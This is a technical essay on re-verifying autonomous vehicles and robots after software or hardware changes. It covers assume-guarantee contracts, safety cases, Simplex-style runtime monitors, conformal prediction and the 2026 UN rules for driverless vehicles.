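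Engineers may have grounds to believe that simple software contains no faults, for example because they have proved it correct. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines this belief with the operating record from before the change. That could help with a small program that triggers an emergency stop, but it would hardly help with a network that detects pedestrians.

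### Records detailed enough to reuse

Records that lack detail are also easier to misuse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. In their example, it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total number of errors, nobody can tell how many dangers the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

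The missing detail matters even more after an update. If the new version is meant to miss fewer dangers in exchange for more needless interventions, engineers need a baseline for each, but the old total of four errors doesn't show how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for each decision. With such a log, engineers can select old decisions made in the conditions where they intend to use the new version, and run the new monitor on the same data. They still have to judge the results with care, because if the old monitor made the car brake, nobody saw what would have happened if it had continued.

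## Can parts be verified separately, so that a change affects only some of the evidence?

A new pedestrian detector doesn't change a car's brakes, so ideally engineers would verify the detector again and keep the evidence about everything else. To do this safely, they need a written statement of what each part of the car requires from the others. Without one, they can't tell whether the old evidence depended on something the new detector does differently.

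### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states that if a component's inputs satisfy the assumption $A$, its outputs satisfy the guarantee $G$. In compositional verification, engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that its guarantee implies the assumption of any component that receives its output. Suppose a detector with contract $(A_1, G_1)$ sends its reports to a planner with contract $(A_2, G_2)$. If $G_1$ implies $A_2$, engineers can conclude that $G_2$ holds whenever $A_1$ does, without analysing the two components together. This can save a lot of work, because four components with 1,000 states each have up to 10^12 combined states, but only 4,000 when checked one at a time.

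Suppose the detector guarantees that, in daylight, it reports any pedestrian within 40 metres in at most 0.2 seconds. The planner assumes this and guarantees that the car stops before it reaches someone standing in the road ahead. It limits the car to 20 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as it receives a report. The car travels at most 4 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking. The total of 37.3 metres is less than 40, so the planner's guarantee holds.

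A replacement component is safe to insert if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. If $A'$ and $G'$ are the new conditions, this means

$$A \Rightarrow A' \quad\text{and}\quad G' \Rightarrow G.$$

A retrained network that reports pedestrians within 45 metres in 0.15 seconds, again assuming daylight, passes this test. The planner's proof still applies, so engineers only have to verify the network. A larger network might miss fewer pedestrians but take 0.4 seconds. The car would then travel 8 metres before braking and need 41.3 metres in total, so it could hit someone 40 metres away. The planner's proof would still be correct, but its assumption would no longer hold. Engineers could lower the speed limit to 19 metres per second, but they would then have to prove the planner's guarantee again. Even a faster network would fail the test if it worked only in dry weather, because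 the old network didn't need that assumption.

The written statement of limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted for the reused software would have been an assumption of this kind.

### A rover verified by four methods

Contracts also let engineers choose a different verification method for each component. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* for a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. The rover should inspect every point but return to the entrance if the radiation is dangerous.

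| Component | Guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Outputs exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | Recognises when the rover has reached its goal | 47 simulated trips |
| Decision-making agent | Chooses the next point, or the exit if radiation is dangerous | Model checking |
| Radiation sensor | Classifies each reading as green, orange or red | Proof by hand |

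The agent assumes that the radiation status is always green, orange or red, which follows from the sensor's guarantee. Matching the contracts in this way let the researchers show that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if the rover has a valid position and the radiation reading is not negative. They then wrote a second agent in another language, Dafny, and proved that it met the same contract, so they did not have to verify the other three components again. A programmer would still have to translate the Dafny agent by hand before it could run on the rover.

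The combined result is only as strong as the evidence for each part. In the navigation tests, the rover stopped 21 centimetres from its goal on average. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and accepted the component, although the worst trip ended 43 centimetres away. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, but it must be at least 3.7 centimetres, because one trip ended 8 centimetres from the goal and another 43. The localisation contract requires a single position but no particular accuracy, so a component that always reported the entrance would satisfy it.

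Engineers can also lose part of a contract when they translate it for a verification tool. One of the agent's guarantees is that it inspects each point it reaches. The first version written for the model checker did not specify which point, so an agent could skip point 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting point 5. The researchers noticed this and added a stricter check.

The rover's contracts require that something happens "eventually" but set no deadlines, so a detector that reported a pedestrian after the collision would satisfy such a contract. The method also excludes contracts that depend on each other in a circle, such as when the detector needs the car to drive smoothly and the planner needs good detection to do so. Luckcuck and colleagues looked at 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would suit 20 of them. Most of the unsuitable papers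 concerned swarms or other systems with an unspecified number of similar parts.

### Contracts for learned components

A useful contract is hard to state for a neural network, because nobody has a formula for telling from the pixels whether an image contains a pedestrian. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, a 2018 proposal, restricts the contracts to "safe regions", so the evidence holds only within those regions.

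Engineers can also work out what the rest of the system needs from the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a network to estimate its position from camera images. They first check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway when every estimate is perfect, which reveals any faults unrelated to the network. An algorithm then works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and rules out the sequences of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which is the least a network must satisfy to guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway in the model.

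By the same reasoning, the 0.2-second limit for the pedestrian detector is stricter than necessary. The car needs 33.3 of the 40 metres for braking, so the detector can take up to 0.33 seconds to report a pedestrian. Engineers who insisted on the original contract would reject a network that takes 0.3 seconds, even though the car could still stop in time.

The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the real network and camera satisfy the weakest assumption, because nobody can model the camera and every change of light precisely enough. They propose using the assumption as a requirement for training and testing, and as the basis for a runtime monitor. The aircraft's true position may not be available during operation, so the monitor may have to work from the estimates alone, and in that case it has to reject some harmless sequences.

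### Guarantees that usually hold

Tests of a learned component can show only that its guarantee holds with some probability. Suppose a detector, a tracker and a planner each meet their guarantees for 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. If they fail for different pedestrians, all three meet their guarantees for only 99.7 per cent. With ten such components, the figure could be as low as 99 per cent.

For components that engineers can verify only by testing, splitting up the system can therefore increase the work. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in a million crossings, engineers need about 3 million crossings without a failure. If they divide the permitted failures equally among ten components, each component may fail only once in 10 million crossings, which takes about 30 million tests per component to show. Splitting the system is worthwhile only if testing a component costs far less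 than testing the whole car, or if proofs cover most of the components. Evidence also varies in strength, and a code review supports a weaker claim than a proof. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), an early account of the rover method, discusses a way to define confidence in the verification of each component.

An update to one component can also change the failure rate of the next component in the chain. If the new detector misses pedestrians in several consecutive images, while the old one missed them in single images at random, the tracker may fail more often than it did in its tests. This can happen even if both detectors meet the same contract.

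### Failures that no contract mentions

The detector's contract covers detecting real pedestrians but doesn't limit false alarms. A new network could meet the contract and still raise ten times as many false alarms. The planner would brake for each one, as its own contract requires, and the car behind might not stop in time. A larger network could also slow down the computer it shares with the planner, so that the car brakes late. Engineers can add limits on false alarms or computing time to the contracts once they have thought of these problems, but they still need to test the whole car to find interactions they haven't thought of.

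Some failures also involve several systems that each behave correctly, as when the four vehicles at a four-way stop wait for one another forever. Checking the parts of one vehicle against their contracts would not reveal this. Someone has to state the requirement that traffic keeps moving and check it for all four vehicles together.

### Whether compositional verification is affordable

In 2018, Sifakis wrote that despite intensive research, nobody had developed automated methods for inferring a whole system's properties from its components without an unreasonable amount of computation. Sifakis also argued that learned components cannot be verified because their developers do not build them from requirements.

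Later work has only partly resolved these doubts. Păsăreanu and colleagues automatically derive a requirement for a learned component, but they cannot prove that the network meets it. Luckcuck and colleagues join their contracts by hand. Joining contracts is routine logical work, so language models that write proofs could probably do much of it.

Other difficulties would remain. In an earlier project on a similar rover, some of the same researchers could not verify the planner's requirements by model checking on grids larger than 4 × 4. They switched to a proof that covers grids of any size, but only for a simplified planner. There, they also started from the requirement that the rover never runs out of battery and showed that the components' contracts imply it. When they later applied their new rules to the same rover without choosing a requirement to prove in advance, they could derive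 only that it recharges fully when required.

The main argument for contracts is the lack of a better alternative. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends them on the grounds that building and verifying one faithful model of a whole system with learned components is generally intractable.

### Updating the safety case

A change to a component also affects the safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe. Engineers can link each claim in it to the model, proof or test that supports it. When they change a component, they follow the links and reopen only the claims that depend on it. For the car with the 40-metre detector, this might look as follows:

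| Claim | Evidence | After a new detector | After new tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at 40 metres in 0.2 seconds | Track tests | Reopen | Keep |
| It stops within 33.3 metres from 20 metres per second | Braking proof and measured braking rate | Keep | Reopen |
| It therefore stops in time | Comparison of the contracts | Keep if the first claim holds again | Keep if the second claim holds again |

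If simulations of the whole car also support the last claim, either change reopens it. A missing link is dangerous because the claim keeps evidence that no longer applies. Even when the link exists, it can only prompt a review. Boeing reviewed the hazard rating of the MCAS flight software after making the software more powerful, but left the rating unchanged.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error. They propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes, and have built the design part. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when it becomes critical. When an engineer saves the file of required properties, a plugin reruns PRISM, a model checker that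 calculates probabilities, and rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety case. Engineers still have to link the results of a second model checker by hand. As described, the plugin watches the properties file but not the robot model, so a change to the model alone would not trigger an update. The researchers did not measure time or effort, or follow a real change to a robot through the process.

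Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. An engineer enters each requirement into a template, and their software turns it into a formal property. After a model checker has checked the property, the software replaces the old result in the safety case. If the proof comes from a theorem prover, engineers still update the safety case by hand. The researchers tried this on 12 properties of four systems: a mail robot, a controller for a painting robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. For the mail robot, they showed that the probability of running out of power at any office is below 0.5. The diagram of its software has only eight states, but the full model, which includes variables such as the battery level, has 643,972. Checking this property took about 40 seconds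 for each office.

The automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds of computing time for each system, not counting the verification itself. Filling in a template takes an engineer 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. Yan and colleagues estimate that this saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the property by hand and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the claim, so the first round saves little time. If the design later changes but the requirements don't, engineers could also reuse handwritten properties, so the software would mainly save the 1 to 2 minutes of updating each claim. It would also prevent claims from keeping outdated results, which may matter more. But the researchers did not measure either benefit, because they did not change a design and regenerate the evidence in any of their four case studies.

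Both projects verify models of the software, so after a change engineers also have to check that the models still match the code. Both also automate evidence that a computer can regenerate in minutes. For a driverless car, the expensive evidence comes from track tests and months of driving. Engineers would save far more if they could reliably identify which of those tests remain valid after a change, but Abeywickrama and colleagues leave automating that analysis to future work.

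## Can checks during operation reduce what must be verified beforehand?

Contracts limit how much evidence a change invalidates, but engineers still have to verify the new detector or planner itself. With runtime assurance, they let a complex component drive without proving it safe, and add a much simpler one that takes over before the car enters a situation it can't escape. Ideally, they then have to verify only the simple component and can replace the complex one as often as they like.

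### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally drives. Engineers don't have to prove that it is safe.
- A fallback controller can do less, but engineers have verified it.
- A monitor checks many times per second whether the fallback could still keep the system safe. If it soon could not, the monitor puts the fallback in control.

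Simplex was originally a way to introduce new control software while a system keeps running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. They demonstrated it on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. According to Jackson and colleagues, it has a complex main controller and a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

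For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can be full braking. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and starts braking 0.2 seconds after the monitor's signal. To stop, it needs

$$15 \times 0.2 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 \text{ metres}.$$

The monitor must act before the gap shrinks to this distance. If it checks ten times per second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must trigger braking at any gap below 23.25 metres. If the planner can also accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the limit rises to about 24.1 metres.

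The limit allows for the worst that any planner could do between two checks, so engineers can retrain the planner every week without changing the rule. But if worn brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 31.1 metres to stop. If the monitor still triggered braking at 21.75 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 8.7 metres per second.

Other systems need a more complicated rule. Engineers have to find a set of states from which the fallback is certain to recover, and they often use a Lyapunov function to find it. This function is a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, so a system that starts below a certain level stays below it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that such proofs are easier because the fallback doesn't need to do everything the main controller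 does.

The safe set that engineers can certify is often smaller than the true one. If they could prove only that the car stops within 30 metres, the monitor would intervene about 8 metres too early. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by calculating the safe set for the current situation and switching between several fallbacks. Their design kept the system safe when they injected faults, and it gives the main controller more freedom to act.

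Engineers also have to decide whether the fallback should hand back control after it has taken over. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which proposes a way to switch back. Without one, a plastic bag on the road could end a car's journey.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two Simplex systems on real hardware (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In both, the neural network and the safety functions share a chip, but a small supervising program isolates them so that a fault or cyber-attack on the network's side cannot reach the safety functions.

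One system uses a 769-parameter network to balance a pendulum upright. A monitor calculates an instability index and switches to a fallback controller when the index passes a limit. The network regains control only once the index falls below a second, lower limit, which prevents rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network made it less stable and the fallback stabilized it. Calculating the index added less than 0.4 microseconds to each control cycle. A full cycle, including the network, took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

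The other system is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. A person must then confirm that it may continue. The researchers set these speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. To check that the limits took effect early enough, they drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle of 100 milliseconds. The mechanism worked in these trials, but there were too few of them to estimate how often it would miss an obstacle.

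The corridor is only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. The researchers made these zones smaller, relying on the network never commanding more than 1 metre per second. The protection at the sides therefore depends on the component that the monitor is supposed to guard against. In one run, they doubled the network's speed to imitate an attack, and the rover still completed the course. But engineers who installed a faster network would have to validate the side zones again.

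### Obstacles that the car fails to see

The braking rule assumes that the monitor knows the distance to the obstacle. In a driverless car, this information usually comes from neural networks that are too complicated to verify. An earlier design called Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which applies fixed geometric rules to LiDAR data. Within its stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

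$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and its settings. If $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.2 metres, for example, the detector finds every obstacle at least 64 centimetres high at a distance of 21.75 metres. To stop for smaller obstacles, the car has to drive more slowly.

Perception Simplex also brakes for harmless obstacles beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this braking by giving the monitor the lane boundaries that the main neural network detects. The car then brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

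The researchers tested this in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded how the network drove on an empty road, then replayed the same commands with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
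| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car stopped safely but never finished the route, partly because each run ended once it stopped. In a different simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planner, which could then steer around it. With this setup, the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision would alone rule out only collision rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence for safety comes mainly from the researchers' proof, which assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that all obstacles are stationary, so it covers a parked lorry but not a pedestrian crossing the road.

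The proof also does not cover cases where the network gets the lane boundaries wrong. If it misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane, the monitor may treat the obstacle as harmless. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the risk in this case can be higher than with Perception Simplex, though never higher than with no monitor. They allow the monitor to use the network's lane boundaries because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so glare could cause both to fail at once.

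### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues argue that a car's monitor must be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They doubt that a conventional monitor can meet all three requirements. A few nearby LiDAR reflections may come from snowflakes, which the car should not brake for, or from a motorcycle, which it must avoid hitting. Adding software to distinguish the two makes the monitor harder to verify.

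In certified control, their alternative, the main controller does the difficult part and supplies evidence that its plan is safe. This evidence, called a certificate, contains the proposed action and a selection of LiDAR readings. The sensor signs each reading digitally, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot invent any. Each reading shows that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and the point that reflected the laser. For a plan to continue straight ahead, a small checker tests three conditions:

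1. Every reading comes from beyond the stopping distance.
2. The readings extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring readings are no larger than a set limit.

If the gaps are at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, any obstacle that exceeds both dimensions would have blocked at least one reading, so no such obstacle can be within the stopping distance.

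The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The controller left out the readings from the confetti, and the remaining readings were dense enough for the checker to accept the certificate. The researchers then made the controller wrongly discard readings from plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. This left too wide a gap in the readings, so the checker rejected the certificate. The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the researchers proved by hand that the checker follows its specification. But these tests don't show how often snowfall would stop a full-size car on the road.

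Improving the snow filter does not require a new proof of the checker. If the filter is faulty, the controller may fail to produce a valid certificate and the car may stop on a clear road, but the checker will still reject readings that leave too wide a gap. The checker can still miss a narrow pole that fits between the readings, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The controller must also provide evidence for its plan, which is difficult for a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

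### Checking each planned manoeuvre

A standard Simplex system needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, remove this requirement by doing more checks during operation. Engineers can apply the same idea to driving by verifying each manoeuvre just before the car carries it out:

1. The planner proposes the next half second of driving, followed by an emergency stop.
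2. The checker calculates everywhere that other road users could be during this time.
3. If the car stays clear of all these places, it drives the half second. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop from the previous check.

In online verification, the car always has an escape route that the checker has already approved, even if the planner is new.

This is difficult because other people could go almost anywhere. At 15 metres per second, the half second, the braking delay and the stop take 3.2 seconds, during which a pedestrian moving at up to 3 metres per second can cover 9.6 metres. The checker would therefore reject most plans at this speed on a street with busy pavements. At 5 metres per second, the manoeuvre takes about 1.5 seconds and a pedestrian can cover only 4.6 metres, so the car could keep moving slowly.

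The calculation also has to finish in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time reachability, which limits the analysis of future states to the computing time available. Other methods look for a safe command by solving an optimisation problem during operation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that, for one such method, the problem may have no solution. If the checker reaches no answer, the car has to use its last approved emergency stop.

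### Predictions with a statistical guarantee

A predictive monitor can be less cautious because it accounts for what people are likely to do instead of everything they could do. Its predictions can be wrong, so it still needs a safety margin, which a method called conformal prediction sets from past prediction errors.

Suppose engineers record 99 predictions of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, measure how far off each one was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 1.2 metres, the monitor keeps the car at least 1.2 metres away from each predicted position. The next pedestrian will be within this margin with a probability of at least 95 per cent, even if the prediction model is poor. In general, with $n$ recorded errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, engineers take the error at position

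$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The guarantee holds only if the new situation comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A new planner may change that distribution, for example because people step back when a car approaches faster. Engineers would then have to record new errors. The guarantee also holds only on average, so coverage of 95 per cent could mean 99 per cent for nine out of ten pedestrians and 59 per cent for the others, who might be running children.

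Very small miss rates also require a lot of data. For $\alpha$ of one in a million, $k$ exceeds $n$ unless engineers have at least 999,999 recorded errors. So although a predictive monitor can reduce needless braking, engineers must still collect evidence about rare events.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changing risk

Other monitors detect signs that the neural network's output has become unreliable. In *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a second neural network learns to compress and reconstruct 6,000 simulated images of streets in clear and rainy weather. When it reconstructs a new camera image badly, that image is probably unlike its training images.

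The researchers used this method to detect images that were too bright. It achieved an F1 score of 98 per cent, a measure that combines the share of bright images detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with this score can still raise many false alarms if bright images are rare. For example, it would score 98 per cent if half the test images were too bright and it detected 98 per cent of them, but also raised an alarm for 2 per cent of the normal ones. If only one image in 1,000 were too bright in ordinary driving, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one. Unfamiliar images also aren't necessarily dangerous, and the car can still overlook a pedestrian in a scene that looks ordinary.

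Hartsell and colleagues therefore use the detector's output as one part of a running estimate of the collision rate. In their example, a pedestrian or another vehicle appears in the car's path. The neural network should slow the car down, and if it doesn't, emergency braking based on radar should prevent a collision. If $R$ is the rate at which such obstacles appear, the collision rate is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = R\,(1-P_{\text{network}})(1-P_{\text{braking}}),$$

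where each $P$ is the probability that the safeguard works in the current conditions. Suppose three obstacles appear per minute, the network handles 99 per cent of them, and emergency braking handles 95 per cent of the rest. The car then has one collision in about 11 hours. If a blurred camera reduces the first figure to 90 per cent and heavy rain reduces the second to 80 per cent, it has one every 17 minutes. At that point, the car could pull over.

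Over 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. Each risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time taken by the detectors that supply its inputs. In one run, the researchers made the images too bright after 27 seconds, and the car crashed 11 seconds later. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 2.7 seconds to stop, so there would have been time to act on a prompt warning.

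A correlation shows that the estimate rises with the danger, but not that the estimated rate is accurate. The probabilities also come from simulations the researchers ran in advance, including 300 for a single safeguard. If engineers replaced the network, they would have to estimate these probabilities again.

### Systems that assess their own competence

An autonomous system can also estimate whether it will complete a whole task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes five indicators of competence: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, the accuracy of the system's model of the world, the match between its goals and the user's, and its past performance. The paper gives detailed calculations for the first two and only outlines ideas for the other three.

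*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested a way to update such an assessment during a task. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places without hitting too many craters. Before setting off, it simulated the trip to each place and chose the one with the best chance of success. On the way, it compared the craters and dust it observed with its predictions, using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. If the index fell below 0.05, the robot repeated the assessment and could change its destination.

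For example, suppose the robot predicts a 60 per cent chance of seeing no craters, 30 per cent of seeing one, 8 per cent of seeing two and 2 per cent of seeing three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and it continues. If it sees two, the index is 0.02, and it reassesses. Even if the predictions are correct, it will see two or three craters, and so reassess, in 10 per cent of cases. A needless reassessment takes only computing time and is much less serious than a needless emergency stop.

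The researchers ran 100 deliveries for each method. When they moved the obstacles during the trip, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with a single assessment at the start. When the obstacles stayed in place, there was no difference.

The robot's model had exactly the same rules of movement as the simulated world, but on a real road a car's model might overestimate the tyres' grip and so introduce the same error into every assessment. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to tell whether a self-assessment is correct, and they consider its relation to formal certification an open question.

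### How much offline work remains

Runtime assurance can greatly reduce testing if the planner and the monitor fail independently. Suppose a manufacturer wants at most one serious collision in 10 million hours. The zero-failure rule requires about 30 million hours of driving to show this for the whole car. The car would also meet the target if the planner created a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback failed in at most one of 10,000 such situations. Engineers could test these two claims with about 3,000 hours of driving and 30,000 staged dangerous situations.

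But suppose fog causes 1 per cent of the planner's dangerous situations and also blinds the monitor's sensor. The car would then have at least one serious collision per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate. The Ariane 5 rocket's backup unit ran the same software as the main unit and failed for the same reason.

A monitor also can't react to anything it doesn't detect. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If a pallet blocks the robot's view so that it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of free space, the monitor should reject the planned movement. But if the monitor relies on an outdated map in which the aisle is clear, it will approve it. This is what Or calls a silent failure, because everything appears to be working normally. Engineers therefore have to verify the sensors and maps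 as well as the braking rule. If people can step out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car in the earlier example must drive at no more than 12.3 metres per second to stop in time. The monitor can enforce this limit only if it recognises that the van blocks its view.

The switching logic also needs verification. When BMW's researchers checked the logic that chooses between two driving channels, they found a fault that activated two operating modes at once. The fallback rarely runs, so ordinary driving provides little evidence that it works. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) note in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* that runtime verification gives precise information about a system's behaviour but covers only some of its possible executions. A monitor can therefore confirm that one drive was safe without revealing that the fallback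 would fail on a later one.

Stopping is also not always safe. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if both cars brake equally hard, the driver needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and on a motorway or in a tunnel, a car's fallback may have to keep driving until it reaches a safe place. That requires steering and detecting other traffic, which makes the fallback nearly as hard to verify as the planner.

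Finally, a monitor that intervenes too often makes the car useless, as Perception Simplex did on nine of ten routes. Even if only one check in a million triggers a needless stop, a monitor that checks ten times per second would stop a car needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at 25 miles per hour would make about 5,800 such stops each week. False alarms are more common than serious collisions, so engineers can measure their rate quickly. But if they make the monitor less cautious to reduce false alarms, they have to show again that it detects real dangers.

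### Which changes need new verification

The designs differ in which changes they tolerate:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What engineers must check again |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | The braking rule and the proof of the certificate checker | Margins based on past errors, risk estimates and the number of needless stops |
| Retrained detector | Guarantees of a monitor with its own detector | Any monitor that uses the retrained detector |
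| Weaker brakes | The formula for the stopping distance | Every limit that uses the old braking rate |
| New LiDAR sensor | The stopping distance | Which obstacles the monitor can detect |
| Motorway instead of city streets | The stopping distance at each speed | The fallback and the assumptions about other traffic |

How well a monitor's verification carries over to a new planner depends on whether engineers proved the monitor correct or only tested it. A proof that covers every possible command also covers the new planner's commands. Tests on 30,000 dangerous situations that the old planner caused are weaker evidence, because the new planner may cause different ones. A new planner can also make the car less useful without making it less safe, for example by following other vehicles more closely, which makes the monitor intervene more often.

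Physical changes are a bigger problem, because the fallback uses the same brakes, tyres and motors as the planner. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how a system moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version that handles both physical and software failures. For the car, engineers could assume from the start that the brakes can slow it by only 4 metres per second squared. The monitor would then intervene in time even if the brakes were that worn, but with good brakes it would intervene more than 9 metres earlier than necessary.

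## What do regulators require before release and after a change?

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on driverless vehicles. The rules come in two texts because countries check cars in different ways. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates if they prove unsafe. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries that approve vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text that the United States and other countries can put into their own law.

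Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the treaty six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. Countries also have to decide whether to adopt the other text. A country that cannot adopt it only has to explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law. China is preparing a national version with more detailed provisions, according to a session report in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from these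 negotiations.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Under both texts, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, the set of procedures a company uses to keep its vehicles safe from development until they are retired. It would cover, for example, who decides that new software is ready and who investigates a near miss. Sidley's account of the draft mentions regular internal and external audits.

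The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system, describing its operational design domain and arguing that the car poses no unreasonable risk there. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. The authority can examine this evidence and ask for more tests.

Under draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors could choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, based on the claims in the safety case. For a shuttle approved only for dry weather, they could simulate rain halfway along the route to see whether it stops safely. If a car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how engineers corrected the problem.

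The guidance also suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself. Even full coverage of all four would not provide a failure rate.

### Why there are few fixed tests

Regulators have traditionally checked cars with fixed tests, such as a required stopping distance from a given speed. The new rules set general duties instead, such as driving without causing a collision. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

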